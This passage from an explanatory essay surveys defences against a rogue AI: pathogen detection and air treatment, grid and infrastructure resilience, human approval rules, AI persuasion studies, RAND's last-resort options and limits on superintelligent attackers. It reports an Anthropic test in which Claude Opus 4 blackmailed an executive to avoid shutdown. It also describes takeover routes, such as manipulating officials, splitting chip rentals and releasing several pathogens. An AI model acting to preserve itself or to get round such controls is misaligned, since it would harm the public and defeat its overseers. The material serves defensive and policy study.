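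Newer models might do better. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Models from 2026 gave more accurate answers. Bad advice seems to have been part of the reason for the trial's result, which many people had attributed to the hands-on skill that a text conversation can't teach, and this obstacle is disappearing. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with 2026 models.

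Another reason not to apply the result directly to rogue AI is that beginners evidently do not always get the best out of the models. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that, on a test of practical virology questions, leading experts scored an average of 22 per cent, beginners with AI help 28 per cent, and the latest models working alone 55 to 61 per cent. An AI pursuing its own plan would decide what to ask and try, and could recruit or deceive a trained biologist instead of a student.

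Automation may also replace some of the manual laboratory work. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a project in which GPT-5 directed an automated laboratory through more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of a test protein from $698 to $422 a gram, though people still had to keep the laboratory running. In another study, published in *Science* in August, AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. Practical work remains a real obstacle, and Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that AI helps researchers less with it than with other tasks, but defenders shouldn't count on that obstacle for long.

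### Noticing an outbreak

Doctors normally test for the diseases they expect, but sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. The sample can come from a patient with an unexplained illness or from a city's wastewater. Patient samples contain more of the pathogen and can be linked to symptoms, but they miss infected people who feel well. Wastewater covers almost everyone connected to the sewers, but the pathogen's genetic material is only a tiny fraction of the total.

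Many countries set up wastewater monitoring during the COVID-19 pandemic. Most of it tests for a list of known pathogens, and relatively few sites sequence everything in the sample. If infections double every three days, a more sensitive system that detects an outbreak when 0.1 per cent of a city is infected gives only about ten days' more warning than one that needs 1 per cent. Those days still matter a lot, because the outbreak grows tenfold in that time.

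Some pathogens barely reach the sewers, and others spread for a long time before anyone becomes ill. HIV had been spreading for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981. Sequencing could find such a virus earlier, but someone would have to recognise it as dangerous among the many unfamiliar sequences in wastewater.

Defenses against a pandemic may be weakest after the pathogen is detected. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and the World Health Organization first called the outbreak a pandemic two months later. Governments would need to agree in advance on what evidence would trigger a response, because an AI that released a pathogen could also spread doubt about it.

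### Slowing the spread

Respirators and clean air work against any pathogen that people breathe in, including one nobody has identified. This is why Buterin wants air filters in ordinary buildings, and why Zaremba intends the OpenAI Foundation to prioritise defences that don't depend on knowing the pathogen.

A standard N95 respirator filters out at least 95 per cent of the particles that are hardest to catch, if it fits closely. Reusable rubber respirators last for years and would suit a stockpile better. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the American national stockpile held about 12 million N95s, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. Respirators also fail when people wear them badly or take them off to eat, and hardly anyone wears one at home, where most infections between household members happen.

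Ventilation replaces the air in a room, and a filter cleans it. If a classroom changes its air twice an hour and a filter provides the equivalent of four more changes, the amount of virus in the air falls to about a third. Far-ultraviolet lamps emit light at about 222 nanometres, which damages microbes but hardly penetrates living skin. In one test in a room-sized chamber, they removed 98 per cent of airborne bacteria within five minutes. Few buildings have the lamps, though, and there is much less evidence on how many infections they would prevent in schools and offices. The light also produces some ozone, so rooms with lamps need ventilation too.

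#### A worked example

Suppose each person with a new disease infects three others. The outbreak will shrink only if each carrier infects fewer than one person on average, so defenders have to prevent more than two thirds of transmission. Respirators that cut transmission by half would bring the number down to 1.5, which isn't enough. Air treatment that cuts it by 40 per cent would bring it down to 1.8. If the two effects are independent, using both gives

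3 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.9.

| Situation | People each carrier infects |
|---|---|
| No measures | 3.0 |
| Respirators only | 1.5 |
| Air treatment only | 1.8 |
| Both | 0.9 |
| Both, but half as many people wear respirators | 1.35 |
| Both, but 40 per cent of spread is not through the air | 1.74 |
| Both, against a disease that starts at 12 | 3.6 |

Two measures that would each fail to stop an outbreak alone can stop it together, though slowly. If each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, a thousand current infections lead to another 9,000 before the outbreak dies out.

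The measures also have to be used where people catch the disease. If a respirator prevents 80 per cent of infections when worn, people must wear it in situations that account for 62.5 per cent of all transmission to halve transmission overall. This would be hard for people who live together.

It is also generous to assume that the measures work independently. Suppose half of transmission happens in workplaces and half in homes. Respirators cut it by 80 per cent at work and 20 per cent at home, an average of 50 per cent. Air treatment cuts it by 80 per cent at work and does nothing at home, an average of 40 per cent. These averages are the same as before, but both measures now protect people mainly at work. Together they leave 4 per cent of transmission at work and 80 per cent at home, or 42 per cent overall. Each carrier then infects an average of 1.26 people, so the outbreak grows.

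An attacker who understood this would avoid the defences, for example by choosing a disease that spreads through insects, food or touch, or one that doesn't spread between people and harms only those exposed at the point of release. It could also release several pathogens at once. If defenders have a 90 per cent chance of controlling each of five pathogens, and the chances are independent, their chance of controlling all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Clean air would still work against every airborne pathogen, but hospitals would have to treat all the diseases at once and scientists would need a separate vaccine for each.

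### Vaccines and drugs

Scientists can design an mRNA vaccine within days of getting a pathogen's genome. The vaccine gives the body instructions for making a harmless piece of the pathogen. Testing and manufacturing take most of the time. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, wants to cut the total time to develop a vaccine from the 326 days it took for COVID-19 to 100.

Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come far too late without measures to slow the spread. If each round of infection takes five days, 100 days is enough for 20 rounds. A disease that starts with one person and triples in each round would in theory cause about 3.5 billion infections in the twentieth round and more than 5 billion in all. If each carrier infected only 1.35 others, as in the case where there were few respirators and the outbreak wasn't stopped, the twentieth round would contain about 400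 infections. So measures too weak to stop an outbreak can still slow it until a vaccine is ready.

This approach does not work against some pathogens. After four decades of work, there is still no vaccine against HIV. Drugs that work on many viruses would help, because doctors could stockpile them before an attack, but few exist, and a virus can evolve resistance. Factories and delivery networks also need power and staff during the outbreak, and an AI could attack those at the same time.

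### Keeping power, water and food going

Attackers can do more lasting damage to physical systems than to software, but engineers can run many physical systems by hand.

On 23 December 2015, hackers took control of operators' computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers and disabled the equipment that connected the control rooms to substations. Staff restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand. Ukraine's older equipment helped because it still had manual switches. More than two months later, the control rooms were still not fully working.

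That attack destroyed little heavy equipment, but in a 2007 experiment, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending it harmful commands. If an AI did the same to the biggest transformers on a grid, manual switching could not replace them. These transformers can weigh hundreds of tonnes, manufacturers build them to order, and a new one may take two to four years to arrive. Utilities share some spares, and standard designs would let one spare fit more sites. Simple protective relays that no remote command can override might prevent such damage.

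A completely dead grid is also slow to restart, because most power stations need outside electricity to start. When a technical failure, not an attack, cut power across Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, operators restarted the grid with power from neighbouring countries and from hydroelectric plants that can start by themselves. Spain's transmission network was fully restored after about 16 hours. It would have taken longer if the neighbouring grids had also been down, or if someone had been trying to stop the restart.

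Keeping industrial control systems off the internet makes them harder to attack, but they are seldom completely isolated. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reached an Iranian uranium plant that had no internet connection, probably on a USB stick, and damaged its centrifuges. Malware can also arrive on engineers' laptops or in suppliers' updates. A one-way link that lets data leave but physically can't carry commands back removes some of these routes.

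Water companies can often run pumps and add chlorine by hand, and storage tanks give them some time. But pumps need electricity, so a utility with four days of generator fuel would struggle in a longer power cut. World cereal stocks equal roughly 30 per cent of a year's use, or three to four months' supply, though China holds a large share. Shops hold only a few days' stock, so fuel and transport shortages would leave a city short of food long before the world ran out of grain. Cash and paper records would help shops keep selling when payment systems are down.

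These reserves make takeover harder as well as helping people survive. A government that can restore power in six hours has little reason to give in to an AI that threatens to cut the power. Refusing is much harder if the attack would leave the country without large transformers for two years. Falling back on manual control also requires people who know how to do it, and companies that hand their control rooms to AI are likely to let those people go. Regular drills would preserve the skill, but they cost money and sometimes interrupt service. The American hospitals and utilities with the least protection against hackers are often those that can least afford drills.

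### Weapons, robots and vehicles

Nuclear command systems are unusually isolated, partly because they are old. The American system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* goes further and recommends keeping advanced AI out of nuclear weapons control and critical infrastructure, as one way to raise the takeover threshold.

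An AI with no access to the launch system might still mislead the people who control it. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve more missiles. A hostile AI could fake a more convincing warning. Leaders are harder to deceive if they have independent sensors and more time to decide.

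Drones, robots and cars are more exposed, because manufacturers update them remotely. Whoever steals the key that authorises updates could take over an entire fleet. In 2015, two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it, and its maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Manufacturers can limit the damage by sending each update to a few machines first and by requiring several people to approve it. They can also fit a switch that cuts power to the motors whatever the software does. More than 4 million industrial robots are in use, but most of them stay in one place on a factory floor, which limits what an AI could do with them outside, though this will offer less protection as mobile robots become more common.

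Stopping a machine isn't always harmless either. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked the streets. Cities that rely on driverless vehicles would need enough ordinary vehicles and drivers to keep ambulances and food moving while the driverless fleet is shut down.

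## How can people and institutions resist manipulation and respond to a rogue AI?

People can override almost every defence described so far. An employee of a DNA company can release a flagged order, an engineer can bypass a safety relay, and a minister can tell both of them to hurry. An AI that couldn't break the defences might succeed by manipulating the people who run them.

### How an AI could work through people

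A rogue AI's quickest way to manipulate people may be to impersonate someone else. In early 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with AI-generated fakes of the company's finance chief and several colleagues.

An attacker can also manipulate people by slowly earning their trust. A person or group using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping to maintain XZ Utils, a free compression tool found in most versions of Linux. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed its overworked maintainer to share control. In 2024 Jia Tan hid a back door in the tool. A Microsoft engineer discovered it a few weeks later after noticing that logging in took half a second too long. An AI could do the same in thousands of projects at once.

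An AI could also pay people to run errands that look harmless, and blackmail might work on people who refuse the money. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, an AI managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, although Anthropic had designed the test to leave the model few other options.

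Political influence is the slowest route, and the AI might not need to lie. If a ministry relies on an AI to draft its briefings, the AI can choose which facts the minister reads about a proposed limit on AI. It could also help friendly candidates write speeches and raise money.

### How persuasive is AI?

The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Oxford University and the UK's AI Security Institute. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

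The AIs moved opinion about 13 points further than the control conversations did. Every group of people moved opinion less than the AIs did, even when the best performers could win up to £1,000.

| Who did the persuading | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
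| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters lost by about four points, even though they had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours. Most had then had another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years asked people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

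The AIs seem to have won mainly by saying more. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The AIs' lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AIs to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much participants' opinions changed, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were misleading them.

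Most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AIs nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

#### What about trained officials?

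These experiments show that AI is good at changing what paid volunteers think and at getting them to give up a few pence, but not how often it could get a trained official to break a rule. The volunteers had no procedure to follow, no colleague to consult and no job to lose. An official at a DNA company can agree with a customer's whole argument and still refuse to ship the order until the identity check comes back.

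On the other hand, the AIs in the experiments had only one short conversation and could not offer money or make threats. A rogue AI could study its target for months and approach many people. If one official in a thousand would give in, and the AI can try 2,000 of them independently, it has about an 86 per cent chance of finding at least one. As with rejected cloud accounts, the defence is to make refusals set off an investigation. An official who gets a strange request should have an easy way to report it, and somebody should compare the reports.

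Given the result about speed, institutions could require that any case for an exceptional step be short and written, and that nobody act on it until the next day. This would remove much of the AI's advantage in volume. But an AI writing at human length still did as well as coached champions, and nobody measured whether its effect faded overnight, so the official deciding would also need other people's judgement.

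### Making one deceived person insufficient

Some organisations already require two people for certain actions, because any one person might be mistaken, bribed or mad. In an American missile launch centre, two officers have to turn keys at the same moment, and the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both. Banks often have one person prepare a large payment and another approve it. The same rule could cover copying a model's weights, releasing a flagged DNA order or sending an update to every car in a fleet. It should also cover changes to the list of approvers, because otherwise an AI could add a name to it.

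A second approver helps only if they can find out something the first doesn't know. Another Arup employee on the same video call would have seen the same fakes, but a call to the finance chief's usual number would probably have exposed them. An AI that fools each of two approvers one time in ten will fool both one time in a hundred if their mistakes are independent. Their mistakes won't be independent if both ask the same AI assistant to summarise the request.

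People also stop reading requests when they have too many to approve. Someone who sees 200 legitimate requests a day will soon be approving them without looking. Organisations would do better to require approval only for a few actions that are hard to undo, and to give approvers time to make their own enquiries.

#### Who is asking, and is it a person?

A familiar face or voice is no longer good evidence of who is calling. A physical security key is much better, because it signs a request with a secret number that never leaves the device. An AI can copy a manager's voice from a recorded speech, but it can't produce the signature without the key. Attackers therefore look for ways around the key. In 2023, criminals got into the casino company MGM Resorts by phoning its help desk and posing as an employee, and the attack cost the company about $100 million. A help desk has to make replacing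 a lost key at least as hard as stealing one.

One proposal for proving that someone online is human is a "personhood credential", which a trusted body would issue once to each person. The holder could use it to prove to a website that an account belonged to a real and distinct person, without giving a name. An AI could then no longer pose as 10,000 angry voters for almost nothing. It could still pay 10,000 people to lend it their credentials, but at $20 each that would cost $200,000, and some of them would probably tell someone about it.

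Credentials wouldn't make people harder to persuade. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that labelling messages as AI-generated made them less persuasive.

### Checking who rents computers and moves money

Cloud companies could ask large customers for proof of who owns the business, where its money comes from and what it plans to run, and ask again if its use suddenly grows. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. On 16 November 2026 it further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The restrictions are meant to hold back a rival, but data centre operators can't enforce them without knowing who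 their customers are, which would also help them spot a rogue AI. An AI that had recruited a real company with a real director would be much harder to catch.

Banks have more experience with this kind of checking, and it has often depended on luck. In 2016 thieves used stolen credentials from Bangladesh's central bank to order transfers of nearly $1 billion from its account in New York, and they got away with $81 million. Many of the other orders were held up partly because a bank branch's address included the word "Jupiter", which happened to appear on a sanctions list. A fixed delay on large payments to new recipients, with a call back to the sender, would be more dependable. An AI could split its money into small payments to avoid the delay, but that would take longer and leave more transactions for banks to notice.

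### Reporting trouble and switching systems off

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of learning about them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after tracing it, but it had missed several warnings in the weeks before. A duty to report would help more if it covered early warning signs, and if staff could take them to an outside body when their managers were too busy to listen. Other developers could then look for the same behaviour in their own models.

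A company also has to decide in advance who can stop a system. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that began buying and selling shares by mistake. The firm had no proper plan for such an emergency, and one attempted fix made things worse. Knight lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. An AI company could let any engineer on duty stop a model without asking permission, which would also leave the AI less time to argue against being stopped. The company could protect engineers who do this in good faith and require several people to agree before anyone restarts the model.

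This rule works less well where stopping an AI does harm. If one person could halt the AI that manages a hospital's drug supply, an attacker would need to fool only that person. A hostile AI might also try to provoke a shutdown of the systems searching for it. Operators of such systems need a manual fallback or an older, simpler program that can take over immediately.

### What could people do after an escape?

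If an AI has reached only a few machines, engineers can respond much as they would to any serious hack. They isolate the machines, cancel every password and key the AI might have seen, and save the logs. They then look for other copies and rebuild from backups the AI can't have touched. The shipping company Maersk lost almost its whole network to the NotPetya malware in 2017. It could rebuild in about ten days because a power cut had taken one crucial server in Ghana offline before the malware could reach it. Most organisations could deliberately keep an offline copy. But unlike NotPetya, a capable rogue AI might watch the repairs and change its methods.

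#### Three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) of RAND considers what options would remain if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened human survival or the continuity of the American government. He limits himself to three measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with global reach, and finds none of them reliable.

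The most destructive is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that could produce damaging voltages in electronics below. One weapon would create a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. For this to make sense, Vermeer argues, four things would have to be true:

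- The pulse would have to disable the AI's computers. But a windowless metal building can cut its strength tenfold, and data centres are often well shielded.
- The United States would need enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them.
- The attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. It would probably do great damage to power grids, while shielded robots might keep working.
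- Other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating against what looked exactly like a first strike.

People might shut down the internet to stop a rogue AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. One way is to make the largest network operators withdraw the information that tells traffic where to go, but most of them are probably outside the United States. Another is to disable the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. This might be more practical, because nine of the 12 organisations that run them are based in the United States and the other three are in friendly countries. However, other computers keep copies of the records for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Vermeer thinks cutting every physical connection would be impossible, since there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables as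 well as satellites and private networks. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but the AI would still be running, and people would have to hunt it down without the internet.

The last option is to send other AIs after the rogue AI. Some could copy themselves onto machines and use up the computing power that the rogue needs. Others, which Vermeer calls hunter/killer AI, would find the rogue's copies and delete them. These could run on whole data centres while the rogue scavenged for machines. But a hunter might need as much independence as the rogue to beat it, and people might then lose control of the hunter too. Vermeer considers these AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative.

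Vermeer excluded local measures, such as cutting power to a cluster of data centres, and anything that needs lengthy negotiation with other countries. His conclusion is therefore discouraging for a government that waits until the AI has spread everywhere, but it doesn't rule out a good response in the first few days. He also thinks that plans agreed with other countries beforehand could provide better options.

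#### Exercises and prepared plans

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a fictional global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants had to work out what the attack meant for the country and recommend a response.

Exercises like this can reveal simple problems before a real emergency. Officials may find that no one has clear legal authority to order a cloud company to switch off a region, or that emergency phone numbers are stored only in an online directory. They can then agree who decides what and practise using radios and paper lists. They would also benefit from rehearsing the early hours of an incident, when nobody knows whether the cause is an AI, a foreign army or a failed router.

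Players know that an exercise isn't real, though, and scenario writers can include only tricks they have thought of. A rogue AI might also have read the plan. Governments could keep the most sensitive parts on paper, but that would make them harder to share and update.

### The US–China incident channel

American police could not reach a rogue AI on Chinese servers, and an attack by an American model could look like an attack by the American government. On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). China confirmed this the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements side by side. They are almost the same, except that the American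 one calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it.

Neither statement defines an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. He says each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on a threshold for passing on the warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks anything affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

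Progress since September has been slow. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the details were still unsettled (Veja, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

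Even a working channel helps only if the other side answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The channel also needs strong authentication, because a rogue AI could gain a lot by sending a false warning or reassurance. If the two governments solve those problems, each could use the channel to convince the other that an emergency measure is aimed at an AI and not at them.

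### Could the defences themselves concentrate power?

Several of these defences would create records of who rents computers, who pays whom and who is behind each account. A government could use them to find a rogue AI, but also to find a journalist's source or an opposition party's donors. Emergency powers carry the same risk. In 2022 Canada's government had banks freeze more than 200 accounts linked to protests by lorry drivers, and a judge later ruled that its use of emergency powers had been unreasonable. Many governments have already shut down the internet during protests and elections, and better tools for shutting it down would make this easier.

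The records could also help the AI. In 2015 the American government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check files on 21.5 million people, many of which included details of debts, drug use and foreign contacts. Such files would be very useful to an AI looking for officials to blackmail. This is a concrete version of Buterin's worry that a powerful AI could capture a system of universal surveillance.

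Supporters can reply that some checks need little personal information. Cryptography can let a person prove that a trusted body has verified them without revealing their name, and let two cloud companies find the customers they share without showing each other the rest of their lists. The proof protects people only if its issuer is honest and keeps no secret record. The issuer must also serve people without ordinary identity papers, or the checks will shut them out of much of public life.

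Another reply is to limit the checks to very large customers. A law that covered only those renting more than 1,000 advanced chips from one company would affect hardly any private individuals. But an AI could rent 900 chips from each of ten companies under ten names, and by Karnofsky's figures those 9,000 chips could run 90,000 copies of it. To close that gap, the companies would have to check who owns and pays for smaller accounts, so the checks would gradually reach more people.

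Courts can limit how governments use these powers. A law might let officials cut off a suspected rogue AI immediately, but require a judge's approval within 72 hours to keep it cut off and require the decision to be published within a year. Secret courts have a less encouraging record. From 2006, a secret court in the United States repeatedly approved the bulk collection of phone records. The public learned of this in 2013, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it.

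Some defences threaten liberty more than others. Requiring two people to approve a dangerous action, or letting an engineer stop a model, involves no monitoring of the public. Checks on computing and money involve some monitoring and need strict limits. Monitoring private conversations for signs of AI manipulation is the hardest to justify, because somebody would have to read the conversations, and whoever decided what counted as manipulation would gain a great deal of power over political argument.

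## Can defences hold against an opponent smarter than the people who built them?

Engineers designed most of the defences described so far with human attackers in mind. An AI much cleverer than those engineers might find weaknesses that no person would. Some researchers think people can still design defences that would hold, because some tasks are impossible or would take impractical amounts of resources, however intelligent the attacker is.

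### Limits that apply to any mind

In the RAND report *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025) hypothesise that limits on computation, information and what anyone can do with physical objects could make a break-in slow and resource-intensive even for a superintelligence, and give people time to notice it. They don't claim that perfect defence is possible. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, which describes the wider research programme, leaves open whether any practical safeguard could constrain such a system.

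The method comes from ordinary security engineering. Engineers start with building blocks that rest on mathematics or physics, such as ciphers. They add rules for combining the blocks, working practices that people can follow, and a threat model, which states exactly what the attacker can do. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to treat superintelligence as one more threat model, though an extremely demanding one.

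Many ciphers use a 256-bit key, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. An ordinary computer erases information as it works, and physics sets a minimum energy for each step that does so. Even at three degrees above absolute zero, just counting through all the keys on such a computer would take about 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules, more than the Sun emits in 10²⁰ years.

A clever attacker would look for a shortcut instead, and nobody has proved that none exists. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, sets no practical limit on what AI can do. Its results are mostly about methods that solve every instance of a problem, but an attacker has to solve only the instance it faces. Pebblebed, an investment firm's blog, gives the theory more credit, pointing out that "hardness" is defined precisely enough for people to prove bounds on it, while "intelligence"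 is not. Both can be right, because a proof that some task is hard helps a defender only if the attacker can't reach its goal without doing that exact task.

Information is a firmer limit, because no one can deduce a fact that has left no trace in anything they can observe. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* assumes that even a superintelligence with unlimited computing power is bound by physical law. Prediction is also limited in chaotic systems such as the weather, where small measurement errors grow quickly. If the errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days. An AI planning a coup might be similarly unsure how crowds, generals and markets would react, and would have to leave room for surprises.

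### Alice, Bob and AIvan

To illustrate the hypothesis, Vermeer and Heitzenrater imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan tries to intercept. As AIvan becomes stronger, Alice and Bob add protections. At first AIvan can find keys stored on their computers, so they move the keys offline. They shield their equipment with a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, to keep stray signals from revealing anything. They switch to post-quantum ciphers, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. By the end AIvan can invent new physics, and Alice and Bob fall back on a one-time pad.

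A one-time pad is a list of random letters as long as the message, and only Alice and Bob have a copy. Alice numbers the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds each letter of the pad to the matching letter of the message, going back to A when she passes Z. With the pad TMN, the message YES becomes RQF. But the pad ECJ would turn NOW into RQF, and for every other three-letter message there is exactly one pad that gives the same result. All 17,576 pads are equally likely, so RQF tells AIvan nothing except that the message has three letters. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved the general result in the 1940s:

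P(message | intercepted text) = P(message).

Intercepting the text should not change the probability AIvan gives each possible message. More intelligence or computing power makes no difference, because the text contains no information about which message was sent.

The proof holds only if the pad is truly random and secret, and Alice and Bob never reuse it. Soviet agencies reused some of their pads in the 1940s, and American codebreakers read parts of thousands of messages as a result. The pad also doesn't stop anyone from changing a message. If AIvan guesses that Alice wrote YES, it can shift the letters of RQF so that Bob reads NOW. Alice and Bob therefore need an authentication code too. Some of these codes, like the pad, stay secure however much computing power the attacker has.

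But Alice and Bob have a very simple job. They know each other, could exchange pads beforehand, and only want to keep a secret. A hospital has to act on records, invoices and software updates from people it has never met. An attacker might succeed there without breaking any cipher, by getting the hospital to accept a harmful instruction as a normal one, and no theorem rules that out.

#### People as a way round security

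AIvan could also trick Bob into reading it the message. Engineers call a way round the main protection a "side channel", such as working out a key from how much electricity a chip uses. Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as side channels too. They argue that an AI can't count on persuading anyone, and that each attempt might expose it. They suggest requiring several people to authorise an action, or splitting a secret among them.

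In a common scheme for splitting a secret, five people hold shares, any three can recover the secret, and any two shares reveal nothing. If an AI has an independent 10 per cent chance of winning over each holder, its chance of winning over at least three is about 0.9 per cent. But if its chance with each holder is 60 per cent, its chance of winning over at least three is about 68 per cent, so the secret would be safer with one person, at 60 per cent. Requiring all five shares would lower the risk to about 8 per cent, but then losing a single share would make the secret unrecoverable.

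Yudkowsky played five games in which he took the part of an AI and tried to talk a person into letting it out of confinement, and he won three. We can learn little about real AIs from this, since the sample is tiny and the players kept the conversations secret, but it's some evidence that even a skilled persuader sometimes fails.

One critic of RAND's paper accepts this part of the argument but finds most of the rest weak. Human attackers have already beaten several of the safeguards the paper relies on. Stuxnet reached a plant that had no internet connection, a person can carry a secret out of a Faraday cage, and limiting the data that leaves a machine does little if the AI needs to send only a short message. The critic also doubts that experts would have time to keep reassessing the defences if AI improved quickly. An AI might not need to disable everything if it could kill 1 per cent of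 the population and frighten the rest into obeying. The critic still finds the idea hopeful, because defences that stopped an AI when it tried to do harm would work no matter who had built it, even if someone had published the model.

### Ten routes and three barriers

Defenders have to protect many things at once, and small doubts about each add up. If there are ten separate routes to catastrophe, and defenders have an independent 90 per cent chance of having closed each one, the chance that they have closed all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of closing all ten, they would need to be about 99 per cent sure of each.

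The AI still has to find an open route. If it tries routes at random, and each failure has an 80 per cent chance of leading people to shut it down, its chance of success is about 12 per cent. But a more intelligent AI is more likely to work out in advance which route is open. If it always could, its chance of success would be 65 per cent.

Putting several barriers on each route helps a great deal. If a route has three independent barriers, and the AI passes each with probability 0.2, it gets through all three with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent. But the barriers may not be independent. They might all run on the same operating system, or one administrator might have the passwords to all of them. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a common flaw that lets the AI through all three, its chance of getting through is

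0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 0.058,

or about 5.8 per cent. Adding a fourth barrier with the same flaw would only reduce this to 5.2 per cent, while halving the chance of the flaw would reduce it to 3.3 per cent. Defenders therefore need breadth, so that no easy route stays open, and on each route they need barriers that fail for different reasons. A proof-checking program, a mechanical relay and a suspicious official make a better set than three programs from the same supplier.

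A smarter attacker changes the numbers themselves. The table below assumes ten routes with three barriers each and no common flaws.

| AI's chance of passing each barrier | AI's chance of getting through one route | Chance that all ten routes hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8% | 92% |
| 0.4 | 6.4% | 52% |
| 0.6 | 22% | 9% |

The same defences that are very likely to hold against one AI are very likely to fail against an AI three times as good at passing a single barrier. A good record against one generation of AIs may therefore be weak evidence that the defences will hold against the next. There may also be an eleventh route that nobody has thought of, with no barriers on it. If the AI has an even chance of finding and using it, the 92 per cent in the first row falls to 46.

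### The route nobody has thought of

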